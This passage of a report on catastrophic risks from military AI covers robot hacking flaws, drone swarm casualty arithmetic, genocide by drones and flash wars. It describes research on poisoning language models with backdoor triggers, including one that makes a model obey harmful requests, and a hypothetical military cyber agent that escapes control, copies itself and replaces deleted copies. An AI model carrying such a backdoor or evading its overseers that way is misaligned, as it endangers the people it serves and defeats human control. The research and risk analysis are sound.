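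Testing was still patchy eight years later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that only four of 19 fast-track programmes had done the recommended cybersecurity assessments on time or planned to, compared with three of 12 the year before. Several others had tested late or intended to, which leaves less time and money for repairs. Most programmes also lacked a strategy for "zero trust", the principle that a system should verify every user and device, even those already inside its network. GAO's review covers the Pentagon's costliest weapons, so it is a poor guide to the cheap drones that the Pentagon now wants in bulk.

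Independent testers are also overseeing fewer weapons. The Pentagon's test office had 173 on its oversight list in May 2025 and dropped 90 of them after an order from Hegseth, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), though some of the 90 had been cancelled or merged with other programmes. But the office set up new cyber and space units and staffed them faster than most of its other teams, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

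### A flaw that could spread from robot to robot

More is known about the weaknesses of civilian robots, because researchers can buy them and publish what they find. On 20 September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four models from the Chinese company Unitree, two four-legged and two humanoid. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that the robots accepted set-up messages over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and relied on encryption keys built into their software, which Makris had already published. Anyone within range could use the keys to take complete control of a robot, and the researchers said an infected robot could then find and infect others nearby without human help.

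Their published demonstration only restarted a robot. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that how far an infection would spread depends on how owners have set up their robots and whether they install the fixes. The researchers first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, after the disclosure, it announced that it had finished most of the fixes. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing one of the affected models, and Makris said the force had ignored attempts to warn it.

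A year later Olivier Laflamme, another security researcher, found new flaws in Unitree's G1 humanoid, which weighs about 40 kilograms and costs $20,000. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a hacked G1 could be used to hack another, though Laflamme tried this with only two robots in the same room. This time the company cooperated, repairing the faulty part of its online service within about two months and paying Laflamme $5,000. Flaws in the robot itself take longer to fix, and in late August The Hacker News could not confirm that any software release had fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

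An infection of this kind keeps growing only if each hacked robot infects, on average, more than one other before someone repairs it. That average is n × v × s, where n is the number of robots that come within range, v is the share of them that are vulnerable, and s is the probability that the attack works. In a warehouse with 20 robots in range, half of them vulnerable, and an attack that works 80% of the time, the average is 20 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8, and the infection would probably spread through the building. A police robot that never comes within range of another can't infect any. An attack over Bluetooth therefore needs many robots close together, as they might be in a flying swarm, while an attack through online updates does not.

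### Poisoned training data

An attacker who cannot reach the machines may still be able to tamper with the data their software learns from. Language models, the technology behind chatbots and most AI agents, learn from vast amounts of text on the public web, where anyone can post. In an attack called poisoning, someone plants text that teaches the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger such as a particular phrase. Testers who don't know the trigger will probably miss the backdoor.

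Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

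With 250 documents, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. A hundred documents were not enough. The largest models learned from about 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000, or 0.00016% of what those models learned from.

Making a model produce gibberish disables it but doesn't turn it against anyone, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns that the study does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex scheme for stealing data. The team also did not test whether these backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment,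 more training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor.

In another, more troubling experiment, the researchers gave a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, a short round of extra training to refuse harmful requests, with some poisoned examples mixed in. The model learned to obey such requests when they came with the trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

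An army trains its targeting software mainly on images and sensor readings that it or its contractors collect, so a stranger could not poison the training data just by posting on the web. Someone inside a contractor might be able to, and could perhaps train drones to ignore or attack any vehicle with a certain mark. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to an attack first and the defender can then inspect the data and the model.

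### Military agents that attack computer networks

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) think that people who worry about killer robots should worry more about AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks for armed forces. They reason that a rogue drone eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, which a rogue program doesn't need.

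One argument is that states would probably design autonomous hacking agents to attack a rival's power, water and fuel supplies, because threatening these services is a cheap way to coerce it. A small country might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its government. Rivalry would push states to use agents before testing them properly. An agent that escaped control could copy itself, spread pieces of its model across many computers and replace any copies that defenders deleted, and the defenders might never know whether they had found them all.

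Some of this risk is supported by evidence. Dubber and Lazar divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from scouting the target to doing the damage, and cite AI tools or demonstrations for each of the first six. They report that Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean units already use language models to process stolen emails and map networks. They also point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs that caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without using AI.

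The rest was hypothetical when Dubber and Lazar wrote in June 2025. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous military cyber agent, and they called the final stage, where the agent decides for itself what to do, the weakest link. AI agents have improved a great deal since then. The break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 make autonomous hacking harder to dismiss, but they don't show that an agent can keep running for months while split across distant computers. Dubber and Lazar concede that such an agent would be slow and hard to coordinate, though they expect engineers to solve this within a few years.

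The paper is weakest on how many people would die. It borrows a definition of catastrophe that puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end. That tsunami killed about 230,000 people, less than a quarter of the million deaths this report counts as a global catastrophe. The paper's worked example ends with an agent wiping an electoral roll eight days before a vote, which would cause a political crisis but not mass deaths.

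Attacks on power grids could kill more people, especially if hospitals and water pumps stopped for weeks. But an agent that blacked out a region would also cut the power to its own copies there, and people can often restore supplies by hand. When hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and restored it within hours. Dubber and Lazar recommend manual controls, paper records and separate networks, so that an intruder in the water system can't move on to the electricity supply.

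### AI on both sides

The risk from hacking depends largely on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) notes that an AI system that helps defenders find flaws may also help attackers exploit them faster. The report recommends delaying wide access to AI abilities that favour attackers while making more use of AI in defence.

If AI cut the time needed to find a flaw like Laflamme's from three months to three days, a maker that searches its own software before selling it would gain at least as much as an attacker, because it could remove the flaw before any robot left the factory. For machines already in use, the attacker would gain more. The danger lasts until the last owner installs the fix, and AI does little to speed up an owner who ignores updates or an army whose drones are in crates near the front. Faster searching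 should therefore favour defenders of new, well-maintained systems and attackers of old, neglected ones. The weapons that GAO described in 2018 seem closer to the old, neglected systems.

AI also changes who can attack. States with skilled hackers usually have something to lose from mass killing, mainly because the victims may retaliate. Small groups that want to kill many people have mostly lacked the hacking skill, but an AI agent could supply some of it.

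### From a hack to a global catastrophe

To kill a million people with hacked machines, an attacker would need a large fleet of similar machines, a flaw that they all share, access that lasts until the killing is done, and operators who cannot switch the machines off. Each condition has nearly been met somewhere, but there is no known case of all four occurring together. Russia put the same software on almost 200,000 drones, Unitree's robots shared a flaw, the Pentagon's testers mostly went unnoticed, and a drone that does not respond to radio signals cannot be switched off in flight.

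The conditions are not independent, though, so it would be a mistake to give each a small probability and multiply them. Someone who controls a fleet's update server can insert the same flaw into every machine, keep reinstalling it and make the machines reject their operators' commands. One break-in might satisfy three of the conditions.

A hacked fleet of 200,000 drones would have to kill an average of five people per drone to reach a million deaths, and at any moment many of the drones would be in storage, unarmed or out of battery. They would also be near one war, so the deaths would not be spread across several world regions. Killing people across several regions would take a weapon that many countries buy from one supplier, or an attack on infrastructure in many countries at once. Extinction is even less likely, because hacked drones cannot rearm themselves. False data in a nuclear warning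 system might do far more harm than a hacked fleet.

Armies can make each condition harder to meet. Running independently written programs on different machines guards against shared accidents and also stops an attacker from using one flaw against all of them. Keeping machines off networks helps too. In *Sandworm* (2019), Andy Greenberg writes that the NotPetya malware wiped the servers that controlled access to the shipping company Maersk's network, except for one in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. Maersk used the copy on that server to recover.

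Digital signatures let a machine reject any update that its maker has not approved. They protect against someone who breaks into the distribution server, but not against someone who alters the code before the maker signs it. In 2020 the American company SolarWinds signed and sent out an update in which Russian hackers had hidden a backdoor, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it.

Engineers can also prove mathematically that a program is free of certain kinds of flaw. This used to be too laborious for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years. AI models can now write such proofs, and nobody needs to trust the AI, because a separate program checks every step. But a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify. Even if Unitree's robots had run software proven never to mishandle memory, they would still have accepted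 commands from anyone who knew the keys.

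## Whether swarms of armed drones could kill on a global scale

A hacker would have to use drones built for another purpose, but a government could build a fleet designed to kill civilians. This second possibility made autonomous weapons famous. The drones in the Future of Life Institute's first *Slaughterbots* film (2017) recognise a face and fly at the person's head. Their fictional manufacturer claims that $25 million worth of them can wipe out half a city, as Zachary Kallenborn recounts for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped to make the film, showed it that year at a meeting of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons.

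### The case for calling them weapons of mass destruction

Russell's main argument is that killing more people with autonomous weapons doesn't require more soldiers. An army that wants to kill ten times as many people with rifles needs roughly ten times as many soldiers, and it has to recruit, feed and persuade them all. A drone that finds its own targets needs no pilot, so a small staff could launch a hundred or a million, depending on how many they could afford. A few people could then kill a city's population, as they can with a nuclear weapon.

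Aguirre estimated what killing people with drone swarms might cost, and Maas and colleagues repeat the calculation. It assumes that a drone costs $100 and that half of all drones succeed, so each death takes two drones, or $200. Doubling this to cover delivery gives $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. A single Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, costs about $48.5 million with its three warheads, though it could kill more people. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms would probably be somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but that a state might still prefer drones because it can build them without uranium or plutonium.

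Kallenborn, who specialises in drone swarms and weapons of mass destruction, wants governments to put armed, fully autonomous swarms in the same legal class as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He argues that a swarm can pass any threshold of casualties if its owner adds enough drones. To show that swarms are easy to enlarge, he notes that Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. He also thinks that such swarms could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians, because this may take near-human intelligence. His proposal would have practical effects, since treaties already ban weapons of mass destruction from the seabed and from orbit.

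Kallenborn could be right about the classification even if swarms pose no danger to humanity as a whole. He mentions thresholds of one or two thousand casualties. Maas and colleagues quote him as expecting swarms to match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not most other major nuclear weapons. Also, Intel flew its drones in light shows, where nobody was jamming or shooting at them.

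### How many drones a country can make

Maas and colleagues based their doubts about supply on a 2019 forecast by Janes, a defence information company, that the whole world would buy about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. According to Ukraine's defence minister, that country's armed forces alone received 3 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025, or about 2,000 every six hours (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*). The pilot of an FPV drone wears a headset that shows what the drone's camera sees.

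Ukraine made more than four million drones of all kinds in 2025, and its defence ministry planned to make over seven million in 2026, according to *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026). It made 800,000 in 2023 and 2.2 million in 2024 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*), so output has roughly doubled every year. In July 2026 President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine was producing ten million a year and would produce 20 million (President of Ukraine, *Our Ultimate Goal Is Not Russia without Gasoline, but Ukraine without Russia*, 2026).

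He may have been describing capacity, which is often well above actual output. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, puts capacity at more than eight million FPV drones a year. But in 2024 manufacturers ran at only 37% of capacity because the state could not afford to buy more, according to *Ukraine's Drone Economy*, an assessment by the consultancy Grey Dynamics.

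Forecasts of drone sales have also been far too high. In 2018 Alexey Turchin relied on a projection that companies would sell 67 million consumer drones in 2021, but Maas and colleagues put actual sales in 2020 at about five million.

A country that wanted tens of millions of drones would now need China's help. Almost 89% of Ukrainian producers depend on Chinese components, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*, and Grey Dynamics estimates that China controls 80% of the global supply chain for drone parts. This gives China some power to stop another country's programme, but no other country has similar power over China's.

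### Drones used per death

When Kallenborn and Turchin wrote, they had little combat evidence beyond a drone raid on a Russian base in Syria in January 2018. Kallenborn puts the raid at ten drones and Turchin at 31. The war in Ukraine now allows a rough test of Aguirre's assumption that two drones are enough to kill one person.

Ukrainian units earn points for hits they can prove on video. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results* gives 819,737 hits for 2025, including nearly 240,000 on personnel. Dividing the three million FPV drones by 240,000 gives 12.5 drones for each soldier hit. This is probably too high, because many drones were aimed at vehicles, equipment and other drones. Dividing by all the hits gives 3.7 drones per hit.

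Neither figure is exact. Some of the three million drones were probably still in storage at the end of the year, which would make the true ratio lower, but other weapons, such as reusable bomber drones, must have scored some of the hits, which would make it higher.

Several reports, such as ArmyInform's *Nearly 820,000 Targets Hit and 240,000 Russians Eliminated* (2026), also treat these hits as deaths, but the ministry's own wording is "killed or critically wounded". The total is plausible. Forces News' *Drone kills* cites a British defence ministry estimate that 415,000 Russian soldiers were killed or gravely injured in 2025. Ukraine's 240,000 would be 58% of that, close to the 60% of Russian losses that Ukraine's security council attributes to FPV drones. The British estimate may draw on Ukrainian reports, though, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

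If half of the soldiers hit died, which is only a guess, each death took about 7 to 25 drones. Aguirre's figure of two drones per death could still be right for a surprise attack on a crowd. Soldiers at the front expect drones, so they hide from them, jam them and shoot at them, while people in a shopping street would do none of this, at least during the first attack.

Russia's use of long-range drones, however, suggests that attacks on cities need not be so deadly. Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in 2025, according to Just Security. UN monitors confirmed about 2,500 civilian deaths in Ukraine that year from all weapons. Even if Shaheds had caused all of those deaths, Russia would have launched more than 20 drones for each one. Russia aims many of them at power stations and other infrastructure, so an attacker trying to kill as many people as possible would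 kill more per drone. But most drones would still miss unless defences were much weaker than Ukraine's. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates that fewer than 10% of Shaheds hit their targets.

Casualties have not risen in proportion to the number of drones. Between January and mid-July 2026, Ukrainian units recorded over a million hits but only about 193,500 Russians killed or seriously wounded, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). The annual rate of casualties had risen by about half since 2025, while planned drone production had risen by three quarters. Many of the extra drones hit equipment, which an army needs to target but an attacker seeking only to kill people might not.

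### Whether a death costs $1,000

Ukrainian officials often say that killing a Russian soldier with drones costs less than $1,000. The figure comes from Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. He told The Economist that each kill cost $878 (Ukrainska Pravda's *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says* (2026)). Three months later he gave Reuters an average of about $918 (RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs to eliminate one Russian* (2026)).

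The $878 covers only equipment, not the crews' pay and training. Brovdi's units are also among the best in the army. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mission Control data* gives a cost of $3,032 per casualty across the armed forces in June 2026, more than three times Brovdi's figure. A casualty may be wounded and survive, but the headline of Euromaidan Press' *$3,032 to kill a soldier on whom Russia spends $65,000* gives the figure as the cost of a kill.

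Other commanders have given higher figures for the cost of killing one Russian soldier. A brigade's chief of staff puts the average at up to $5,000 (dev.ua's *It costs up to $5,000 to kill one Russian infantryman*). In 2024 another commander's budget implied about $20,000 (Business Insider's *Ukraine gives the US a sweet deal with one dead Russian soldier* (2024)), but he was asking for American money at the time. His figure also comes from a different unit and an earlier year, so the gap does not prove that the cost has fallen.

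A price of $1,000 per death therefore looks too low for the army as a whole. If half the casualties die, the ministry's figure works out to about $6,000 per death, which is 15 times Aguirre's estimate. Even so, killing 100,000 people at that price would cost only about $600 million, which dozens of governments could afford.

### Pilots and software

Russell's argument depends on removing the pilots, but Ukraine and Russia still mostly use them. The official tallies do not separate piloted from autonomous strikes, but FPV drones, which are designed for a human pilot, cause most of the casualties.

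These drones are deadly and cheap, but using them on a large scale also still takes an army. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces struck more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November 2026, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). Grey Dynamics says that the branch makes up 2% of Ukraine's armed forces. If those forces number about 900,000, the branch has 18,000 members and hit roughly one enemy soldier per member that month. To hit a million people in a month at the same rate, it would need about 900,000 members.

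Software is taking over parts of the drone pilot's job, most often the final approach after jamming cuts the radio link, but each of these drones still needs a person to fly it to the area and choose the target.

A Shahed drone can fly 2,000 kilometres without a pilot, but the basic model only flies to coordinates that somebody entered before launch and does not choose its own target. Russia's V2U comes closer to full autonomy. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that the V2U carries a small Nvidia computer, navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images, and can search for targets itself. Russia has also set up a centre called Rubicon to obtain new drone technology and train operators, according to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025).

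Coordinated swarms remain small. Grey Dynamics reports that roughly 100 test operations have used groups of three to 25 drones. A swarm of a million would be 40,000 times as large as the largest of these. But an attacker might not need coordination, because a million drones could each search a different street without communicating. This would be less efficient but much easier to program.

The need for pilots could disappear quickly, because software costs almost nothing to copy. In 2018 Turchin noted that the best self-driving systems used about 500 watts and weighed kilograms, and he expected it to take at least five to ten years to fit one on a chip. If the reports about the V2U are accurate, his estimate was roughly right. Once a program can find people reliably, an army could install it on millions of drones within months. Supply, defences and distance would still limit attacks.

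### Three scales of killing

The table compares Aguirre's assumption of two drones per death with the highest estimate from Ukraine, 25 per death. It uses Zelenskyy's figure of ten million drones a year.

| Deaths | Drones needed at two per death | Production time | Drones needed at 25 per death | Production time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | One week | 2.5 million | Three months |
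| 1 million | 2 million | Ten weeks | 25 million | Two and a half years |
| Everyone alive, about 8.3 billion | 16.6 billion | 1,660 years | 208 billion | About 20,800 years |

A large drone industry could now make enough drones to kill a million people. At $6,000 per death, the attack would cost $6 billion, about a ninth of what the Pentagon requested for its autonomous warfare group for 2027. Maas and colleagues' industrial reason for doubting such an attack no longer holds, but their political reason does, because a state with that much money usually has other ways to kill a million people and strong reasons not to.

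Killing everyone on Earth would cost $3.3 trillion at $400 a death, which is more than the world spends on its armed forces in a year. At $6,000 a death, it would cost $50 trillion.

The figure of 1,660 years assumes that production stays at ten million drones a year. If production doubled annually instead, the total would pass 16.6 billion in the eleventh year. Factories would then be making about ten billion drones a year, more than eight times the number of smartphones sold worldwide each year. It is hard to see who would pay for this, and other countries would have years to notice and respond.

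### Nets, walls and interceptors

Paul Scharre argued in IEEE Spectrum in December 2017 that people shouldn't fear slaughterbots. He thought the film was far-fetched in assuming that governments would mass-produce tiny drones to kill civilians, that no defence would work, and that terrorists would get hold of the drones and coordinate a large attack.

Russell, Aguirre, Max Tegmark and Ariel Conn answered Scharre in the same magazine in January 2018. According to Turchin's summary in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, they argued that countries may have good reasons to build large drone armies, that terrorists could obtain the drones, and that defence is harder than Scharre supposed. They expected larger drones to carry many small ones and release them in the last moments of an attack. A net might stop the first drone, but others could make a hole in it for the rest.

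The evidence since then supports Scharre on large drones. Zelenskyy says Ukraine's interceptor drones shoot down at least 90% of Shaheds, and in one night in March a crew of two shot down 23. An interceptor called the Sting costs about $2,500, according to Just Security, far less than the roughly $35,000 that CSIS estimates for a Shahed. This evidence also weakens Turchin's argument that defences always cost much more than attacks and arrive too late.

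Russell and his co-authors seem closer to the truth about small drones. After years of effort, neither army has found a reliable defence against FPV drones, and using a $2,500 interceptor against a $400 drone is a poor bargain. Both armies hang nets over roads near the front, which saves lives but doesn't make the roads safe.

Small drones also depend on the weather. Ukraine's drone forces hit 437 Russian soldiers on a foggy day in November 2026, down from 688 the day before, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*. An attacker could wait for clear weather in one place, but an attack on the whole world in a single day would meet bad weather somewhere.

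### Reaching eight billion people

The drones also have to get near their victims. Turchin notes that a small drone with a ten-minute battery can travel only one or two kilometres. If it can reach anyone within 1.5 kilometres, one launch point covers about seven square kilometres. Covering all the land outside Antarctica, about 135 million square kilometres, would take some 19 million launch points. An attacker could skip the empty areas and start with cities, where a single launch point might have 100,000 people in range, but would need far more launch points per person killed outside the cities.

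Ukraine has shown that a small force can get armed drones to a few targets. In its "Spiderweb" operation of June 2025, lorries carried 117 FPV drones close to Russian airfields. The drones damaged or destroyed more than 40 aircraft, according to Just Security. Ukraine said that the operation took a year and a half to prepare and that every drone had its own operator. A small force could plausibly attack crowds in several cities this way, but probably not people in every town and village.

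Turchin suggests two ways to extend the drones' range. Tiny combustion engines might carry a drone 1,000 kilometres. The three-gram engine he mentions cost $345, far more than a whole drone could cost in his scenario, but he expects mass production to make such engines much cheaper. Drones with solar cells could recharge and travel perhaps ten kilometres a day, but they couldn't cross an ocean.

Two million drones of 100 grams each would weigh 200 tonnes, and 16.6 billion would weigh about 1.7 million tonnes, which fewer than a dozen of the largest cargo ships could carry. Distributing the drones from the ports to wherever people live would be much harder than shipping them.

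People would also hide. Turchin thinks hiding would save few of them, because most families could stay in a basement for only a few days and very few people have access to a proper bunker. He assumes that the drones would still be there when people came out. A drone with a ten-minute battery would have run out of power by then, so the attacker would have to keep sending new ones or build drones that could wait for weeks in rain and dust without repairs.

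Turchin expects some people to survive on remote islands and in nuclear submarines, which can stay submerged for six months or more. If a swarm somehow killed nine people out of ten, about 830 million would be left, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century. He agrees that humanity could recover from a loss on that scale, unless another disaster struck at the same time.

### Turchin's conditions

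Turchin lists four conditions for a global catastrophe in his abstract, five derived from common objections, and three describing the kind of world in which the danger would arise. These lists overlap, and together they contain six distinct conditions.

| Condition | What Turchin thinks it would take | Situation in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | Less than $10 per drone, perhaps less than $1 | FPV drones cost $300 to $400 |
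| Range | More than 1,000 kilometres, perhaps with the help of carrier drones | Shaheds fly 2,000 kilometres but cost about $35,000 |
| Weak defences | Drones outnumber their targets, find gaps in defences and escape lasers and bullets | Met in part for small drones, not for large ones |
| Use against civilians | Militaries build swarms as strategic weapons able to kill civilians, and an arms race, a cyberattack or a mistaken command leads to their use | No government has openly adopted such a plan |
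| Slow progress towards superintelligence | Human-level and more powerful AI arrives at least several years after small, effective robot brains | Doubtful, because general AI has advanced quickly while most small drones still need pilots |
| World disorder | A cold war, a third world war or the spread of failed states | Met in part |

The fifth condition is slow progress in AI. Turchin includes it because if AI advanced quickly, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would probably bring greater dangers before anyone had built billions of drones.

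Turchin's price limit of $10 per drone comes from dividing $100 billion, the most he thinks a superpower would spend on such a weapon, by ten billion drones. Today's FPV drones cost at least 30 times as much. They are larger and more capable than the ones he had in mind, but Ukraine already buys them by the million, so their price may already reflect most of the savings from mass production. Turchin estimated that making a thousand times as many drones would cut the unit cost to a seventh. That would bring a $350 drone down to $50, still five times his limit.

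Turchin puts the chance that drone swarms alone cause human extinction at about 1%, but doesn't show how he arrived at the number. In his scenario, rival powers build enormous stockpiles against each other, as they did with nuclear weapons, and then somebody sends out an indiscriminate order by mistake. This would not require an owner who wants everyone dead. He points out that once such an army existed, the program for killing everyone would be very short, because it would only have to find a human, kill the human and repeat.

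This is a good reason not to build such an army, but the 1% estimate seems too high. No country needs billions of anti-personnel drones to deter another, and the drones would have to be charged, armed and already spread around the world when the order reached them. Even Turchin worries more about drones as one weapon among several in a world war.

### What would change the result

The arithmetic depends on people running the factories. Machines that could build more factories, mine their own materials and repair themselves would allow the number of drones to grow without more workers or money. Turchin discusses partial versions of this, such as robot factories that help to build other robot factories. A country with complete versions could make almost anything in enormous quantities, so drones would be only one of the threats to its neighbours.

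Drones that could kill more than once would help an attacker less than their higher kill count suggests. Turchin imagines a ten-kilogram machine with small bombs or a rifle that could kill 10 to 100 unprotected people. It would cost more and be easier to shoot down. Maas and colleagues add that ammunition would then be the limiting factor.

Very small drones could carry poison instead of explosives. Turchin repeats an earlier estimate that 50 billion microdrones, each weighing 200 micrograms and carrying botulinum toxin, would fit in a suitcase. Together they would weigh ten tonnes, so the estimate seems to contain a mistake. Nobody can build such drones. The lightest flying robot Turchin mentions weighs 400 times as much as one of them and could not carry its own battery or an effective computer.

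A contagious disease would change the result much more. A drone carrying a bomb or a toxin kills only the people it reaches, but an infected person can pass the disease on, so the number of deaths would no longer depend on the number of drones. Maas and colleagues note that several researchers have warned about drones delivering biological and chemical weapons, and think this needs more study. But the disease would cause nearly all the deaths, and preventing such an attack would mainly mean keeping dangerous organisms from people who would use them.

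Drones might also cause deaths indirectly, by attacking nuclear power plants or the canals and ports through which much of the world's food passes. Maas and colleagues doubt that such attacks would kill a million people, and note that they would not require autonomous weapons.

### Killing a chosen group

Drones seem much better suited to genocide than to extinction. The Rwandan genocide of 1994 killed at least 500,000 people, most of them Tutsi, in about 100 days. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part. The organisers had to recruit them by persuasion or threats, and some people refused or hid their neighbours. Organisers with autonomous drones would need far fewer accomplices. Killing 500,000 people at two drones per death would take a million drones, which Ukraine could make in about five weeks. At 25 drones per death, it would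 take less than a year and a half of Ukraine's output.

The killers could program a drone to use a rough proxy for ethnicity, such as a style of dress, an address or a face from a government database. In Rwanda, identity cards stated whether their holders were Hutu or Tutsi. The software would make many mistakes. Kallenborn's doubts about whether swarms can tell soldiers from civilians matter to an army that wants to obey the laws of war, but people committing genocide would probably accept a high error rate.

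A government could be more willing to use small armed drones because it could choose the victims, even if only crudely. A nuclear bomb would kill the government's supporters along with its enemies and ruin land it wanted to keep, while small drones would leave the buildings standing and most of the supporters alive. Maas and colleagues count genocide with drones among the dangers that researchers have studied too little, even if it stayed within one country and so fell short of a global catastrophe.

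## How fast automated decisions could start or widen a war

A few machines could do more harm by starting a war than by killing people themselves. A drone that sinks a patrol boat and kills ten sailors could start a war that kills millions. Writers who fear this often describe a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before anyone can stop it.

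People who warn about autonomous weapons and war often combine three claims: machines may escalate a crisis that both governments want to contain, governments may start more wars when none of their own soldiers will die, and rivals may rush their systems into service without enough testing. These claims need different evidence, and the risks need different remedies. For example, a way to interrupt machines that are escalating a crisis would not restrain a government that wants a war.

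### How sensible rules can add up to a spiral

In April 2011 the price of a textbook on insect genetics passed $23.6 million on Amazon. Two booksellers had left their prices to software, as Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) explains. One program charged 1.27059 times the other's price, and the other charged 0.9983 times the first one's. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, so a $50 book would pass $23.6 million in 55 rounds. Neither program had malfunctioned, and the second was set to charge slightly less than the first.

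Two armed forces that answer attacks automatically could get into the same kind of loop. If one side answers each attack with a times as much force, and the other with b times as much, the fighting grows when a × b is more than 1 and fades when it is less than 1. Suppose one side responds with 20% more force than it received and the other with 10% less. The product is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so the fighting grows even though the second side is holding back. If the second side responded with 20% less force, the product would be 0.96 and the fighting would fade.

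Speed determines how long people have to notice, though it isn't part of this product. At the booksellers' rate of growth, the fighting would become a thousand times as intense after about 30 rounds. Diplomats would have a month if each round took a day, but a minute if each took two seconds.

Real commanders would not know the other side's number. Aguirre points out that commanders want their own weapons to be predictable, but an enemy who can predict a weapon can also trick it. Each side therefore has reason to keep its software secret and vary its machines' behaviour. Engineers can test their own system thoroughly and still learn little about how it will behave against the enemy's.

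Two navies could have drone boats patrolling the same strait, all programmed to return fire and to treat anything that approaches fast within 500 metres as an attacker. If one boat swerved to avoid a fishing vessel and came too close to a rival, the rival would fire. The first boat would fire back, and nearby boats would join in. All this could be over before an officer had finished reading the first alert.

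But this exchange would probably end by itself, because the boats would sink or run out of ammunition. It would become a war only if it set off something larger, such as an automatic missile strike on the attackers' base or a decision by the two governments to retaliate. The governments would have time to think before deciding. A flash skirmish is therefore much more plausible than a flash war.

Automated cyberattacks could continue without running out of ammunition. A 2015 Defense One article describes a hypothetical conflict between two countries whose cyber defences trace each intrusion and attack its source. A single attempted theft triggers a counterattack, and the other country's defences strike back. As the attacks multiply, they cross thresholds that allow the software to strike new networks. The article said such automatic retaliation was technically feasible at the time but was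 not American policy.

A flash war could happen without autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history in which the United States and China fight one although neither has deployed such weapons. In their story, the military has started using an AI adviser before anyone has finished testing it. A ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent a war like this, because people give all the orders.

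### The Flash Crash of 2010

Most accounts of flash war rely on a comparison with the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes.

Prices had been falling all day because investors were worried about Greek debt. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of a large index of American shares. The program aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

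Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold a contract for moments before selling it on. They soon began to trade the same contracts rapidly among themselves. This increased the volume of trading, so the selling program had to sell faster under its 9% rule. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders accounted for almost half of all trading but bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold.

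Other buyers withdrew, and the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell about 600 points in five minutes. Shares in a few well-known companies briefly sold for a penny.

At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3.07 the market had regained most of those 600 points.

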